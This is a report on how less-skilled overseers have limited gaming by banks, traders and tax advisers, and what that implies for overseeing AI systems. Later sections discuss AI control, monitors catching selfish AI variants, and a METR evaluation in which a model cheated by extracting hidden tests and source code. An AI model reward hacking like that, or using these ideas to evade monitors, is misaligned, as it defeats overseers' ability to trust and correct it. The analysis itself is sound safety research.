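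Finance workers did become better educated. In 1990 the share of men with a university degree was ten percentage points higher in finance than elsewhere, and by 2017 it was 24 points higher. But as more Swedes went to university, the cognitive ability of the average graduate fell by around a third of a standard deviation, so a degree became a weaker sign of ability. Böhm and colleagues estimate that talent and education together explain at most a fifth of the rise in finance workers' relative pay, while profits that firms share with their staff explain up to half. A banker who earns three times as much as a bank supervisor may therefore just work for a more profitable employer.

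### When a bank estimates its own risk

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have put in or left in the business, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A committee of supervisors in Basel negotiates international standards, which require more capital for riskier assets by giving each asset a risk weight. If the requirement is 8%, a $100 million loan with a weight of 100% needs $8 million of capital, and the same loan with a weight of 50% needs $4 million.

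The first Basel agreement gave all ordinary corporate loans a risk weight of 100%, so a loan to a very safe company needed as much capital as a loan to a shaky one. Basel II let banks use internal models instead. The bank estimates the probability that the borrower will default within a year, and a formula turns this into a risk weight. Supervisors have to approve the models, which is a lot of work because many banks have more than 100 of them with thousands of parameters.

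A lower estimate thus reduces the capital the bank must hold, and the people who produce the estimate know far more about the model than the people who check it. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested what difference this made in Germany. Banks there moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time from 2007, as supervisors approved the model for each. Suppose a manufacturer had borrowed from two large banks, and only one of them had moved its loan to the new system. Only that bank's estimate affected its capital requirement. But both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default in the same year, so their estimates should have been about equal.

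Banks' estimates of default rates were 22% to 29% lower when they counted towards capital requirements than when they didn't, which cut the required capital for a typical loan by 12.5% to 17.5%. The estimates that counted were also lower than the default rates that followed. If the banks had used the actual rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. The bias appeared in every year up to 2012, when the data end.

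The interest rates banks charged suggest they knew they were understating risk. They charged more on loans under the new system than on loans still waiting to move to it, even though they reported the first group as safer. The understatement was also worse at banks that were short of capital and under the version of the rules that left more of the calculation to the bank. Honest mistakes would not obviously follow that pattern.

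However, banks do not seem to have revised their old estimates, since an existing loan's estimated default risk did not change significantly when it moved to the new system. But for loans made in the first twelve months of the new system, estimates fell short of actual default rates in 2010 by about one percentage point more than for loans made in the twelve months before. Banks may have steered new lending towards borrowers whom their models rated too favourably, without changing the models. That is harder for a supervisor to spot, because a model can look sound when the supervisor approves it and become unreliable once loan officers lend according to its output.

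It is hard to say how much of this was due to a skill gap. Supervisors weren't careless, since they had looked at the models and had often held back approval until there was more data. A better modeller on their side might have caught some of the bias earlier. But Behn and colleagues exposed the bias without a better model than the banks had. They needed a list of who had lent to whom, the estimates each bank had reported, and a record of which companies defaulted. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, already held the loan data. However, this kind of check comes late. By the time the defaults were in, the banks had been through a recession with less capital than the rules were meant to require.

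American data let researchers make a similar comparison without waiting for defaults. Large loans often come from a group of banks, so several banks estimate the same borrower's default risk at the same time. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the estimates of fifteen very large banks on nearly 15,000 such loans between 2010 and 2013. Banks with little capital reported lower default risk than banks with plenty, by as much as one percentage point.

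The pattern remained after Plosser and Santos allowed for lasting differences between banks, which would include any habit of caution that led a bank both to hold more capital and to make gloomier estimates. It was also stronger for borrowers whose shares aren't publicly traded, whose risk is harder for outsiders to check. And the estimates of banks with little capital explained less of the interest rates those banks set, as if they priced loans using some other view of the risk.

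The size of the effect is less certain. The 2014 report says it could change risk-weighted assets on a typical loan by 33%, while slides for *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* say up to 20%. The journal version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), still concludes that banks underreport risk.

The two studies also found the greatest bias in different groups, safe borrowers in Germany and risky ones in America. Both teams explain their result by the same feature of the Basel formula, in which a given change in the default estimate affects capital more when the estimate is low. Behn and colleagues say banks therefore gain most by lowering their estimates for safe borrowers. Plosser and Santos say banks have to lower their estimates for risky borrowers by more to get the same capital saving. Either could be right, since the studies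 measure bias differently, but an explanation that fits both results isn't strong support for either.

Much of the disagreement among banks may also be innocent. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) found that nine large American banks gave substantially different estimates for the same loans, but that only a few were systematically high or low on default risk. With that much noise, a supervisor can't conclude anything from one low estimate. Bias shows up only when someone compares thousands of estimates. Supervisors, though less skilled than the banks, can do this for the whole market, which no individual bank can.

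### Losses that were supposed to be rare

For the securities and contracts it trades, a bank reports a different number, called value at risk. At the 99% level, this is the loss the bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A day with a larger loss is called a violation. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate model should average about 0.63 violations per quarter.

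The World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015) gives an average of 0.08 violations per bank per quarter for a sample of banks from 2002 to 2006, far fewer than expected. The average rose to 1.64 during the financial crisis, from 2007 to 2009, and fell to 0.18 from 2010 to 2012. Weighted by the length of each period, the average for all eleven years is about 0.53, slightly fewer than an accurate model would produce, but the violations were clustered in the crisis, when banks were least able to absorb losses. A supervisor who only counted violations would have concluded that the models were fine, and before 2007 that they were too cautious.

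Models that rely too much on calm years could produce a cluster of violations without any gaming. The evidence for gaming is the link between violations and capital. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that banks had substantially more violations in the quarter after their equity fell. The first draft, *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (2014), put it at three times as many after a fall of one standard deviation. A turbulent market could both reduce equity and cause violations, so the link alone isn't conclusive. To get closer to the cause, the 2017 paper uses a point in the Basel rules where the benefit of underreporting suddenly changes, and concludes that saving capital is part of the motive.

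JPMorgan Chase's 2012 trading loss is the best-known case in which a changed model came before a disaster. Early that year, the bank began using a new value-at-risk model for a large portfolio of credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. The new model immediately showed much less risk than the old one, although the positions had not become any safer. The portfolio later lost about $6 billion. The bank could absorb the loss, so the case fits the record of costly but limited damage.

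### A floor under the models

The Basel committee has since limited how much a bank can gain from its models. Under the output floor, a bank calculates its risk-weighted assets with its own models and again with the standard weights that regulators set. It must then use the larger of its models' result and 72.5% of the standard result.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets under the standard weights and $60 billion under its own models. It has to use $72.5 billion. If its modellers bring their figure down to $50 billion, the bank still has to use $72.5 billion, and the supervisor doesn't have to understand how they did it. However good the modellers are, they can't get the bank's risk-weighted assets more than 27.5% below the standard figure.

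Above the floor, a bank can still gain by understating risk. If an honest estimate would be $85 billion, the bank benefits from lowering the figure to $72.5 billion. The floor also brings back some of the crudeness of the first Basel agreement. For a bank already at the floor, a safe loan and a risky loan with the same standard weight need the same extra capital, and the risky one usually pays more interest.

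The floor is being phased in on timetables that vary between countries, but it has already changed what banks expect from their models. According to the trade-press article *FRTB internal models in fight for survival*, it has left large lenders struggling to justify using their own models for trading risk. European rules now also make it easier to give up models for loans. The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, explains in its guidance (ECB, 2025) that earlier rules encouraged banks to model more of their loans, whereas the current ones let them choose. Until 10 July 2027, banks can apply under a transitional arrangement to stop using models for whole classes of loans. The later review *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025) favours simpler rules such as the leverage ratio, which sets capital against a bank's total assets regardless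 of how risky they are.

### Faster than anyone can react

Bank modellers know more than their supervisors about their own models, but they work at the same speed. High-speed traders work much faster than their supervisors because their computers respond to prices within millionths of a second, while a person needs about a fifth of a second just to react to a flash of light.

Traders use much of this speed to race each other. Suppose the price of a contract on the American share index jumps in Chicago. The shares in the index are now worth slightly more, but for an instant the offers to sell them in New York still show the old price. The firms that made those offers race to cancel them before other firms, which are also racing, can buy. When orders are at the same price, exchanges generally fill the earliest first, so the fastest computer wins, even by a millionth of a second. Thousands of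 these races could take place one after another before a human supervisor noticed the first.

This resembles gaming, although some people would call it ordinary competition. The first-come, first-served rule is meant to reward traders who are willing to offer a good price early, but the winner of a race has only reacted a little sooner to news that everyone was about to see. Firms that expect to lose some races protect themselves by offering slightly worse prices, so other investors bear part of the cost. The harm is spread thinly over a very large number of trades.

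The harm was much more visible on 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged in the afternoon and recovered most of the loss, all within about half an hour. The two federal agencies that supervise the share and futures markets published their joint explanation almost five months later, and academics kept arguing about the causes after that. The agencies could not have stopped the crash if they had needed to understand it first.

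A much simpler mechanism, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, helped during the fall by pausing trading in the main share-index future for five seconds. Prices began to recover soon afterwards, and exchanges later cancelled many of the trades made at absurd prices. Regulators then introduced automatic halts for individual shares and ordered the exchanges to build a common audit trail, so that investigators could reconstruct who had sent which order and when. It took most of a decade to get the audit trail working.

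So people can oversee traders thousands of times faster than themselves, at least in a market like this one. They decide in advance when the machines must stop, and they study the records afterwards at their own pace. AI systems also work much faster than the people who check them, and a similar arrangement could help wherever the harm is slow enough to stop or can be reversed later. The exchanges could cancel a bad trade the same day, but a regulator can't undo a bank failure that has already set off others.

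The case provides very little evidence about gaps in understanding. Traders in a race are faster than their overseers, but what they do is easy to understand, and an investigator with no background in finance could learn it in an afternoon. With enough time and a full record, the overseer can catch up. If the computers had been trading on ideas that the agencies' staff could not follow, a pause would still have stopped the trading, but five months of study might not have been enough to work out whether it was safe to start again.

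## Why did less skilled overseers keep gaming within limits, and how small must the gap be for that to work?

Tax officials and bank supervisors limit the damage from gaming in several ways, some of which take much more skill than others. An exchange can halt trading without understanding the trades, but an auditor has to understand a scheme well enough to object to it. If halts, caps and similar devices were the main limits on gaming in the past, they might also work against gamers who are much further ahead of their overseers. But if gaming was limited mainly by auditors, human experience applies only to gamers whose schemes auditors can roughly follow.

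### Following a scheme once someone explains it

A recent American case shows several restraints acting on one scheme. In 2017 Congress changed how the United States taxes foreign profits. One new rule let American companies deduct certain dividends they received from foreign subsidiaries, and another taxed some of the subsidiaries' profits each year. The rules took effect on slightly different dates, so profit made between those dates could escape the yearly tax and still be paid out as a deductible dividend.

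Liberty Global, an international telecommunications group, arranged such a profit through a plan known as Project Soy. The law firm Davis Polk's note *Divided 10th Circuit Affirms District Court Economic Substance Doctrine* describes the plan. In 2018 the group carried out a four-step transaction among its own companies. This triggered a gain that gave its foreign subsidiaries $2.4 billion of earnings, according to Covington's *Tenth Circuit Grants US Win on Economic Substance* (2026). When the American company transferred its Belgian business to a foreign affiliate, it could treat its gain as a dividend out of those earnings and deduct it.

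Treasury officials had noticed the mismatch in dates and issued a temporary regulation to fix it, just before their power to backdate the regulation ran out. Liberty Global paid the tax that the regulation required and then sued for a refund, which Bloomberg Tax's *Liberty Global $110 Million Tax Plan Fails Substance Test* (2026) puts at $110 million. A district court agreed that the regulation was invalid, because the Treasury had skipped the usual public consultation without good cause. But the company still lost, because the court held that the transaction lacked economic substance. In April 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the decision by two votes to one.

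Like Renaissance's basket options, Project Soy took expertise to invent, but judges who could never have designed it could follow it once they saw it. This restraint can therefore work even when the gap in depth of expertise is fairly wide. Tax law also limits how obscure a scheme can usefully be, because an adviser may have to defend it before a judge who isn't a specialist, and will struggle if nobody else can understand it.

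Someone still has to explain the scheme. Liberty Global did so itself because it had to tell the court what it had done in order to sue for a refund. It even conceded that three of the four steps served no substantial purpose apart from tax. An ordinary tax return comes with no such explanation, so the official has to work one out before the time limit expires. A better adviser can make a scheme much harder to find, but can do little to make it hard to follow once it has been explained.

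### The economic substance doctrine

American courts can deny a tax benefit even when a transaction meets the literal requirements of the law, as the Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine* explains. Preng, Webber and Vasquez's *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention* traces this power to *Gregory v. Helvering*. Evelyn Gregory wanted to get valuable shares out of a company she owned without paying tax on a dividend. She created a second company, moved the shares into it and dissolved it within days, which met the legal definition of a corporate reorganisation. The Supreme Court ruled against her in 1935 because the new company had no business purpose and the reorganisation only disguised a transfer of shares to her.

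Congress wrote the doctrine into the tax code in 2010 as section 7701(o). Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if it passes both of these tests:

- It changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from its effect on federal income tax.
- The taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it, again apart from that tax.

Suppose a company pays $1 million in fees to sell an asset around a circle of its own subsidiaries, and claims a $50 million deduction as a result. It ends up owning what it owned before, minus the fees, so the deal fails the first test. If the company can't name a reason for the deal other than the deduction, the deal fails the second test too. The court can then disregard the deal, and the company loses the deduction even though every step complied with the tax code.

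This removes much of the advantage of being good at finding loopholes. Congress did not have to foresee Project Soy, because the government could apply the same two tests to it as to any other scheme. But a good adviser can prepare for those tests too, for example by building a tax plan around a genuine business deal. When the IRS challenged a transfer of rights by Perrigo, a drug company, the court looked at the firm's overall business goals and easily found a business purpose. It wrote that the purpose test "is not a demanding standard for the taxpayer". Liberty Global had conceded that it failed both tests, so its defeat is little evidence of how well they work against an adviser who has her evidence ready. Davis Polk now recommends that clients record their non-tax reasons for a deal at the time they make it.

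Liberty Global instead disputed the meaning of "relevant", which the statute leaves to earlier case law to define. According to Proskauer's *In Liberty Global the Tenth Circuit Leaves Taxpayers with an Opinion*, the majority held that the doctrine is relevant whenever a taxpayer tries to use the code mechanically to get a benefit that Congress did not intend. The dissenting judge would have confined it to disputes over whether a taxpayer has really done what a provision requires, and thought that a company may choose when to sell a subsidiary. In a different case in November 2025, the Tax Court had ruled unanimously that judges must decide whether the doctrine is relevant before they apply its tests. The tax lawyer Jack Townsend sides with the majority in *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (2026) and calls the company's steps farcical. Davis Polk thinks the ruling gives the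 IRS almost unlimited discretion wherever courts follow it.

Experienced judges therefore disagreed about whether this was gaming, even eight years later and knowing every step of the transaction. The harder it is for overseers to tell gaming from good planning, the more often a broad power like this one will catch honest taxpayers or miss dishonest ones. The doctrine means officials don't have to anticipate schemes, but it works only if judges can tell what a transaction achieves.

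### Caps and changes to the rules

Crude rules require less judgement from overseers. American law generally limits a large company's net interest deduction to 30% of a measure of its income. If that measure is $100 million and the tax rate is 21%, interest can save the company at most $6.3 million a year, however cleverly it structures its loans. The output floor similarly limits how much banks can gain from using their own models. Both limits work only as long as officials can measure what they are limiting. A skilled gamer may be able to relabel interest as rent or a fee, and officials then have to recognise that it is really interest. Caps also hurt firms that borrow heavily for good reasons, so governments are reluctant to use them everywhere.

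The state can also change a rule that people have exploited. This takes authority more than great skill, since the Treasury only had to notice that two dates did not match. It also takes time, and the court struck down the Treasury's attempt to save time.

How quickly gamers find loopholes matters more than how clever the loopholes are. If a loophole takes three years to close and gamers find a new one every three years, on average one is open at a time. If they find a new one every month, 36 are open, even if the loopholes are no cleverer and officials close each one just as quickly. To keep up, the government has to close loopholes faster or limit the total tax they can save, for instance with a minimum tax.

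### Accomplices who might talk

A large scheme needs bankers, lawyers, accountants and clerks, and any of them may go to the authorities. If each has an independent 2% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one of 50 people talks is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64% a year. With five people it is about 10%. These chances don't depend on the official's skill. An informant can also explain the scheme, so the official doesn't have to do the hardest part of the work, and the IRS can pay informants up to 30% of what it collects as a result.

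Real colleagues don't decide independently whether to report a scheme, because they share the profits and the risk. If the scheme is lawful on its face and they believe in it, they may also see nothing to report. The number of people involved also depends on how much each of them knows. An adviser who had mastered every field her scheme draws on could manage with fewer specialists, leaving fewer people who might report her. A lead in breadth of knowledge can therefore weaken this restraint even where a lead in depth would not.

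### How large would the penalty have to be?

Gamers also risk being fined, losing their professional licences and sometimes going to prison. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker argued that a rational offender weighs the gain from an offence against the probability of detection and the severity of the punishment. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to training AI systems.

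Let G be what the gamer gains if the overseer misses the scheme, F what she loses if the overseer catches it, and p the chance that the overseer does. On average, gaming is worth

(1 − p)G − pF

This is zero or less, so that gaming no longer pays, when

F ≥ G(1 − p)/p

Now let p follow the Elo formula, with the gamer D points ahead of the overseer. Then p = 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)), and (1 − p)/p simplifies to 10^(D/400). The smallest penalty that deters is therefore

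F/G = 10^(D/400)

| Gamer's lead in Elo points | Overseer's chance of catching the scheme | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 100 | 36% | 1.8 |
| 250 | 19% | 4.2 |
| 400 | 9% | 10 |
| 800 | 1% | 100 |

The link between penalties and ratings is an illustration devised for this report, not a published finding. It assumes gamers are indifferent to risk, and tax advisers have no ratings to put into it. But it shows roughly how quickly deterrence gets harder as the gap grows, since doubling the penalty offsets only about 120 extra points of the gamer's lead over the overseer.

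Actual penalties are far smaller. The penalty for a transaction without economic substance is 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the transaction. Covington warns clients that the penalty is strict-liability, so relying in good faith on an adviser is no defence. If the IRS catches a taxpayer hiding a scheme that saves $100, he has to pay back the $100 plus $40. Leaving interest and legal costs aside, F/G is 0.4, so the penalty deters him only if the chance of detection is at least 1/1.4, or 71%. The official would have to be about 160 Elo points *ahead* of the adviser to reach that. Most investors in Renaissance's basket options had even less to fear, since before interest they settled for less tax than they would have owed without the scheme.

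An auditor's skill also makes no difference unless there is an audit. If the IRS audited 0.3% of large partnerships at random, deterring cheating would take penalties of more than 300 times the gain, even if auditors caught everything in the returns they examined. If the partnership's adviser were 400 points ahead of the auditor, it would take about 3,700 times the gain. The IRS doesn't choose at random, but these numbers are so far above 0.4 that fines of this kind can hardly be the main reason people pay their taxes. Employers withhold tax from wages and report what they paid, which leaves most workers little to game. Many people and firms also care about their reputation or think they should pay.

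Raising the penalty works only up to a point, because the law usually caps it. If the maximum is ten times the gain, no penalty can deter a gamer who is more than 400 points ahead. Deterrence also fails if the gamer has little to lose. A shell company without assets can ignore a fine of any size, and the owners of a nearly insolvent bank can lose only what remains of their investment. This may be one reason the German and American banks with the least capital understated their risks the most, although they also had the most to gain from it.

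Heavier penalties can also make overseers less watchful. In the model by Agarwal and colleagues, an auditor earns a reward for catching misbehaviour but bears a cost for every audit. If penalties make misbehaviour rare, audits stop being worthwhile, so the auditor does fewer of them. In equilibrium, the share of work the auditor checks equals the gain from misbehaving divided by the difference between the reward for behaving well and the punishment for behaving badly. If the gain is 1 and the difference is 2, the auditor checks half the work. If a heavier penalty raises the difference to 4, the auditor checks a quarter, and misbehaviour is as common as before because its frequency depends on the auditor's costs and rewards.

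In the basic version of that model, an audit always reveals the truth. If audits revealed it only one time in ten, neither of these punishments would deter misbehaviour, even if everything were audited, because the expected loss would be 0.2 or 0.4 against a gain of 1.

### Hanson, Armstrong, and Carlier and Davidson

Hanson argued in 2019 that economists have not found smarter agents to be more harmful. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019) that economists mostly study settings where strong institutions punish an agent who goes too far. He looked instead at politics, where institutions often don't. Hanson had imagined a twelve-year-old monarch who needed advisers, and Armstrong gave two real examples of child kings. Richard III, the official protector of Edward V of England, deposed the boy and probably had him killed.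 Athitayawong became king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, at the age of ten, and his chief administrator removed him after 36 days. Armstrong concluded that agents betray their principals completely when they can get away with it. On this view, the economic literature is reassuring about AI only if institutions or rivals can still punish powerful AI systems.

A list of victims can't show whether child rulers were overthrown more often than adult ones, and Armstrong noted that advisers overthrew many adult rulers too. But the cases support his point about punishment. Once Richard was king, he controlled the courts that might have tried him, so F was close to zero whatever the chance of detection.

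*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) makes a related argument. No contract can list every action and circumstance, so people rely on a structure outside the contract to fill the gaps. A builder whose contract doesn't mention the neighbour's fence still knows he may not knock it down. The paper proposes research on AI systems that could draw on such a structure as people do.

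In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the economic literature for lessons about AI risk. After a long search and asking several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. They also found the models brittle, because each describes a very specific relationship and changing its assumptions can change the result. A finding about managers and shareholders therefore may not apply to other relationships.

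A few of the models do include a principal who is unaware of something the agent can do. In one, an employer doesn't know that a worker can improve short-term results in ways that reduce later profits. The worker does this and the employer loses, but the loss follows almost directly from the assumption that the employer is unaware. We want to know how often overseers will be unaware of something disastrous, and we can't learn that from a model in which the overseer is unaware by assumption.

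Hanson replied that people could make the same complaint about any theory, and that critics should build the models they thought were missing. He also said that models with a limited principal and a perfectly rational agent already existed and did not show huge extra rents. When someone asked for examples, he gave a search page and links to three papers. The questioner reported that in each paper, either only the agent was limited or both sides were equally limited. Research may not have found smarter agents to be more harmful, but that seems to be mainly because hardly anyone has looked.

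Agency rents may also be the wrong measure, because they cover only what the agent gains from the job. If a manager spends her rents on a gun and shoots her employer, the rents don't include the harm to him. Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario needs only rents of the usual size, which AI systems accumulate until they have more influence than people do. The worst harm comes afterwards, so Hanson could be wrong about the outcome even if rents stay modest, as he expects.

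### Have later models filled the hole?

Most of the newer models of AI agents leave out this skill gap. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) attributes the principal's difficulties to hidden information and the cost of checking, without assuming that the principal is less intelligent than the agent. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), AI agents divert computing capacity from useful work to tasks that only raise their scores. Prices partly restrain them, because useful capacity becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer. But the firm's owner knows the agent's objective and correctly predicts what it will do.

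*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) gives Hanson some support. It argues that a somewhat misaligned agent can be worth employing if its abilities open up better opportunities. The same abilities could also lead the agent into worse problems than its principal would have faced, so whether it is worth employing depends on the case.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, takes a view closer to Armstrong's. In Mohseni's model, people have leverage over AI systems that don't care about them only if the systems need something from them or if people can impose losses on the systems. A given loss matters less the more the AI can produce. A loss of $1 billion would cripple an AI economy that produces $2 billion a year but would barely affect one that produces $2 trillion. In the deterrence formula, G grows while F stays the same.

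Mohseni also considers competition between AI variants. Aligned variants, which leave people a share of their resources, grow more slowly than selfish variants, which keep everything, so selfish variants spread unless monitors catch and punish enough of them. If aligned variants leave people 20%, and monitors confiscate everything from the selfish variants they catch, they have to catch at least 20% of them. Detection gets worse if the monitors come from the same population, because some of them will be selfish too. If monitors catch 50% while selfish variants are rare, the selfish variants die out as long as they make up less than 60% of the population. If monitors catch only 25%, that threshold falls to 20%. However, Mohseni assumes that human leverage shrinks as AI becomes more capable, which is a large part of the disagreement between Hanson and Armstrong.

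*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) comes closest to supplying the missing model. In it, a designer knows neither what an AI agent wants nor how capable it is, and an agent can pretend to be less capable than it is but not more. If the more capable agents are also more biased, testing them beforehand doesn't help, and the designer's best option is to allow every agent the same set of actions. This is a crude rule, much like a cap, and the designer can apply it without knowing each agent's skill.

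Bergemann and colleagues also show that a weak monitor can sometimes correct a much stronger agent. A simple version of their set-up shows how this is possible. Say the right action is 10, but the agent prefers 13, and its loss is the square of its distance from 13. The monitor has no idea that the right action is 10. It knows only that this agent always aims 3 too high. It therefore charges the agent 6 for each unit of action a, and the agent now minimises

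(a − 13)² + 6a

The minimum is at a = 10. If the right action were 50, the agent would prefer 53, and the same charge would bring it down to 50, so the monitor never has to work out the right action.

This supports the view that an overseer can control a far more skilled gamer, but the conditions are demanding. The monitor has to observe the agent's bias, perhaps by reading its reasoning, and be free to set any rewards or charges. The model also assumes that the designer knows in advance every action an agent might take, and officials who deal with human advisers often don't.

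## How large are the gaps expected between AI systems and their overseers?

Whether the restraints on human gamers would also work on AI systems depends on how far those systems get ahead of the people who check them. Nobody has measured that lead directly, but researchers have compared AI systems with skilled people on set tasks, and AI companies have published a few figures on how many systems they run and how much those systems do. By these figures, the gap in numbers between AI systems and their overseers is already very large. The gap in skill is much harder to measure, and people who follow AI closely disagree about it.

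### Depth

The best-known measure of depth comes from METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR hired programmers to work through a set of software problems and recorded how long they took. One problem, speeding up a program for testing trading strategies without losing any of its functions, took about eight hours. METR then gives the same problems to an AI system and fits a curve to the results to find its time horizon. The time horizon does not measure how long the system runs, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

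OpenAI's early GPT-2 could manage problems that take a programmer about two seconds, and GPT-5, from 2025, could manage problems that take about three hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) cites a METR result of at least 16 hours for the company's Claude Mythos Preview, which was close to the most METR could measure with the tasks it had. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's results from a new set that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report in The Information, says that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

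An IRS audit of a large partnership takes an average of 345 examiner hours. Going from 40 hours to 345 takes log₂(345/40), or about 3.1 doublings, so at this pace the horizon would reach that length in about eleven months. The trend comes mainly from software and may not hold for tax, so reaching that horizon wouldn't mean AI systems could carry out the audit or defeat it.

A time horizon also can't show how far a system has passed skilled people, because the scale is based on how long those people take. A system that finishes week-long tasks half the time may still be worse than the programmer who finished them in a week. A task that no person can do has no human time, so the scale ends where a large lead would begin. We therefore can't convert a time horizon into an Elo lead over an overseer.

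Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks METR's measure is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, and that its tasks are unrealistic in ways METR has itself listed. A computer scores them, no other agent competes or interferes, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. He wrote in January 2026, before METR added its more open-ended tasks, but most of these limitations still matter for gaming rules. A tax dispute involves an opponent, a limited budget and possible penalties, so a system's horizon in a dispute could be well below its horizon on software. Requiring success 80% of the time instead of 50% also shortens the horizon considerably.

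For some kinds of gaming, though, even a 50% success threshold is too strict. Suppose a system finds a working loophole in only 10% of its attempts. If it can make 30 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. Many attempts can therefore make up for a low success rate, provided the system can tell which attempt worked and the failures don't alert the overseer.

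### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR defined cheating as any behaviour that raised the score by exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy the task ruled out. In one case the model obtained information about the hidden tests that would judge its answer, and in another it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score this reward hacking.

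| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust. Going from 11.3 hours to 270 would take about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. The upper end of the middle interval is nearly six years of full-time work. Leaving out the cheating attempts makes the estimate this imprecise because it removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model.

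The low estimate is the most useful to someone who wants honest work from the model. An overseer worried about gaming can also learn from the cheating, because finding the flaws took ability. But a test that would take a person 270 hours to pass may take only an hour of clever work to break, so the high estimate doesn't measure the depth of the model's ability either.

METR caught the model, which suggests that the overseer was not hopelessly behind in this case. METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was open, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. It added that a future model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. The IRS has the same difficulty interpreting audits that end without a change. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says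 the review did not alter its conclusions.

### Tasks without an answer key

Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding correct answers. This is easiest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and progress has been quickest in those fields. Anthropic says AI systems' scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can rerun the code behind a published paper and reproduce its results, rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

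The November update includes tasks that need more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

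Another METR measure compares costs instead of hours. The *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which an AI system and a human expert achieve the same improvement for the same money. The AI achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that a further 1% of speed took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, although METR considers that figure very uncertain. Six AI models each had up to $10,000 to spend. The best two improved the speed by about 1% and 1.5%, and the estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Stronger models have come out since, but these mid-2026 results suggest that AI systems competing with the best human specialists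 were ahead on small, cheap improvements and behind on harder ones.

Figures from everyday work are also lower than the headline trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI. He finds that the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasters had projected. He attributes the difference to how researchers build tests, since machines can only score tidy tasks.

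Gaming needs both kinds of skill. A program can calculate how much tax a scheme would save under the letter of the law, and can repeat this for thousands of variations. Predicting whether a judge will accept the scheme takes judgement. AI systems may therefore pull ahead at generating arrangements that comply with the wording before they get good at choosing the ones that would survive in court. An overseer would then face many doubtful schemes, and reviewing them could be exhausting even if each one were fairly easy to reject.

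### Speed

Nobody publishes a single figure for how fast AI systems work compared with people, partly because it varies so much by task, but Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of the pace of individual steps. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Its monitors analysed more than 1 billion of the agents' decisions that month. That is about 45 per agent per hour, or one every 80 seconds, day and night. A busy person might make small decisions at that rate too, and a single agent decision could have started an experiment that ran for hours.

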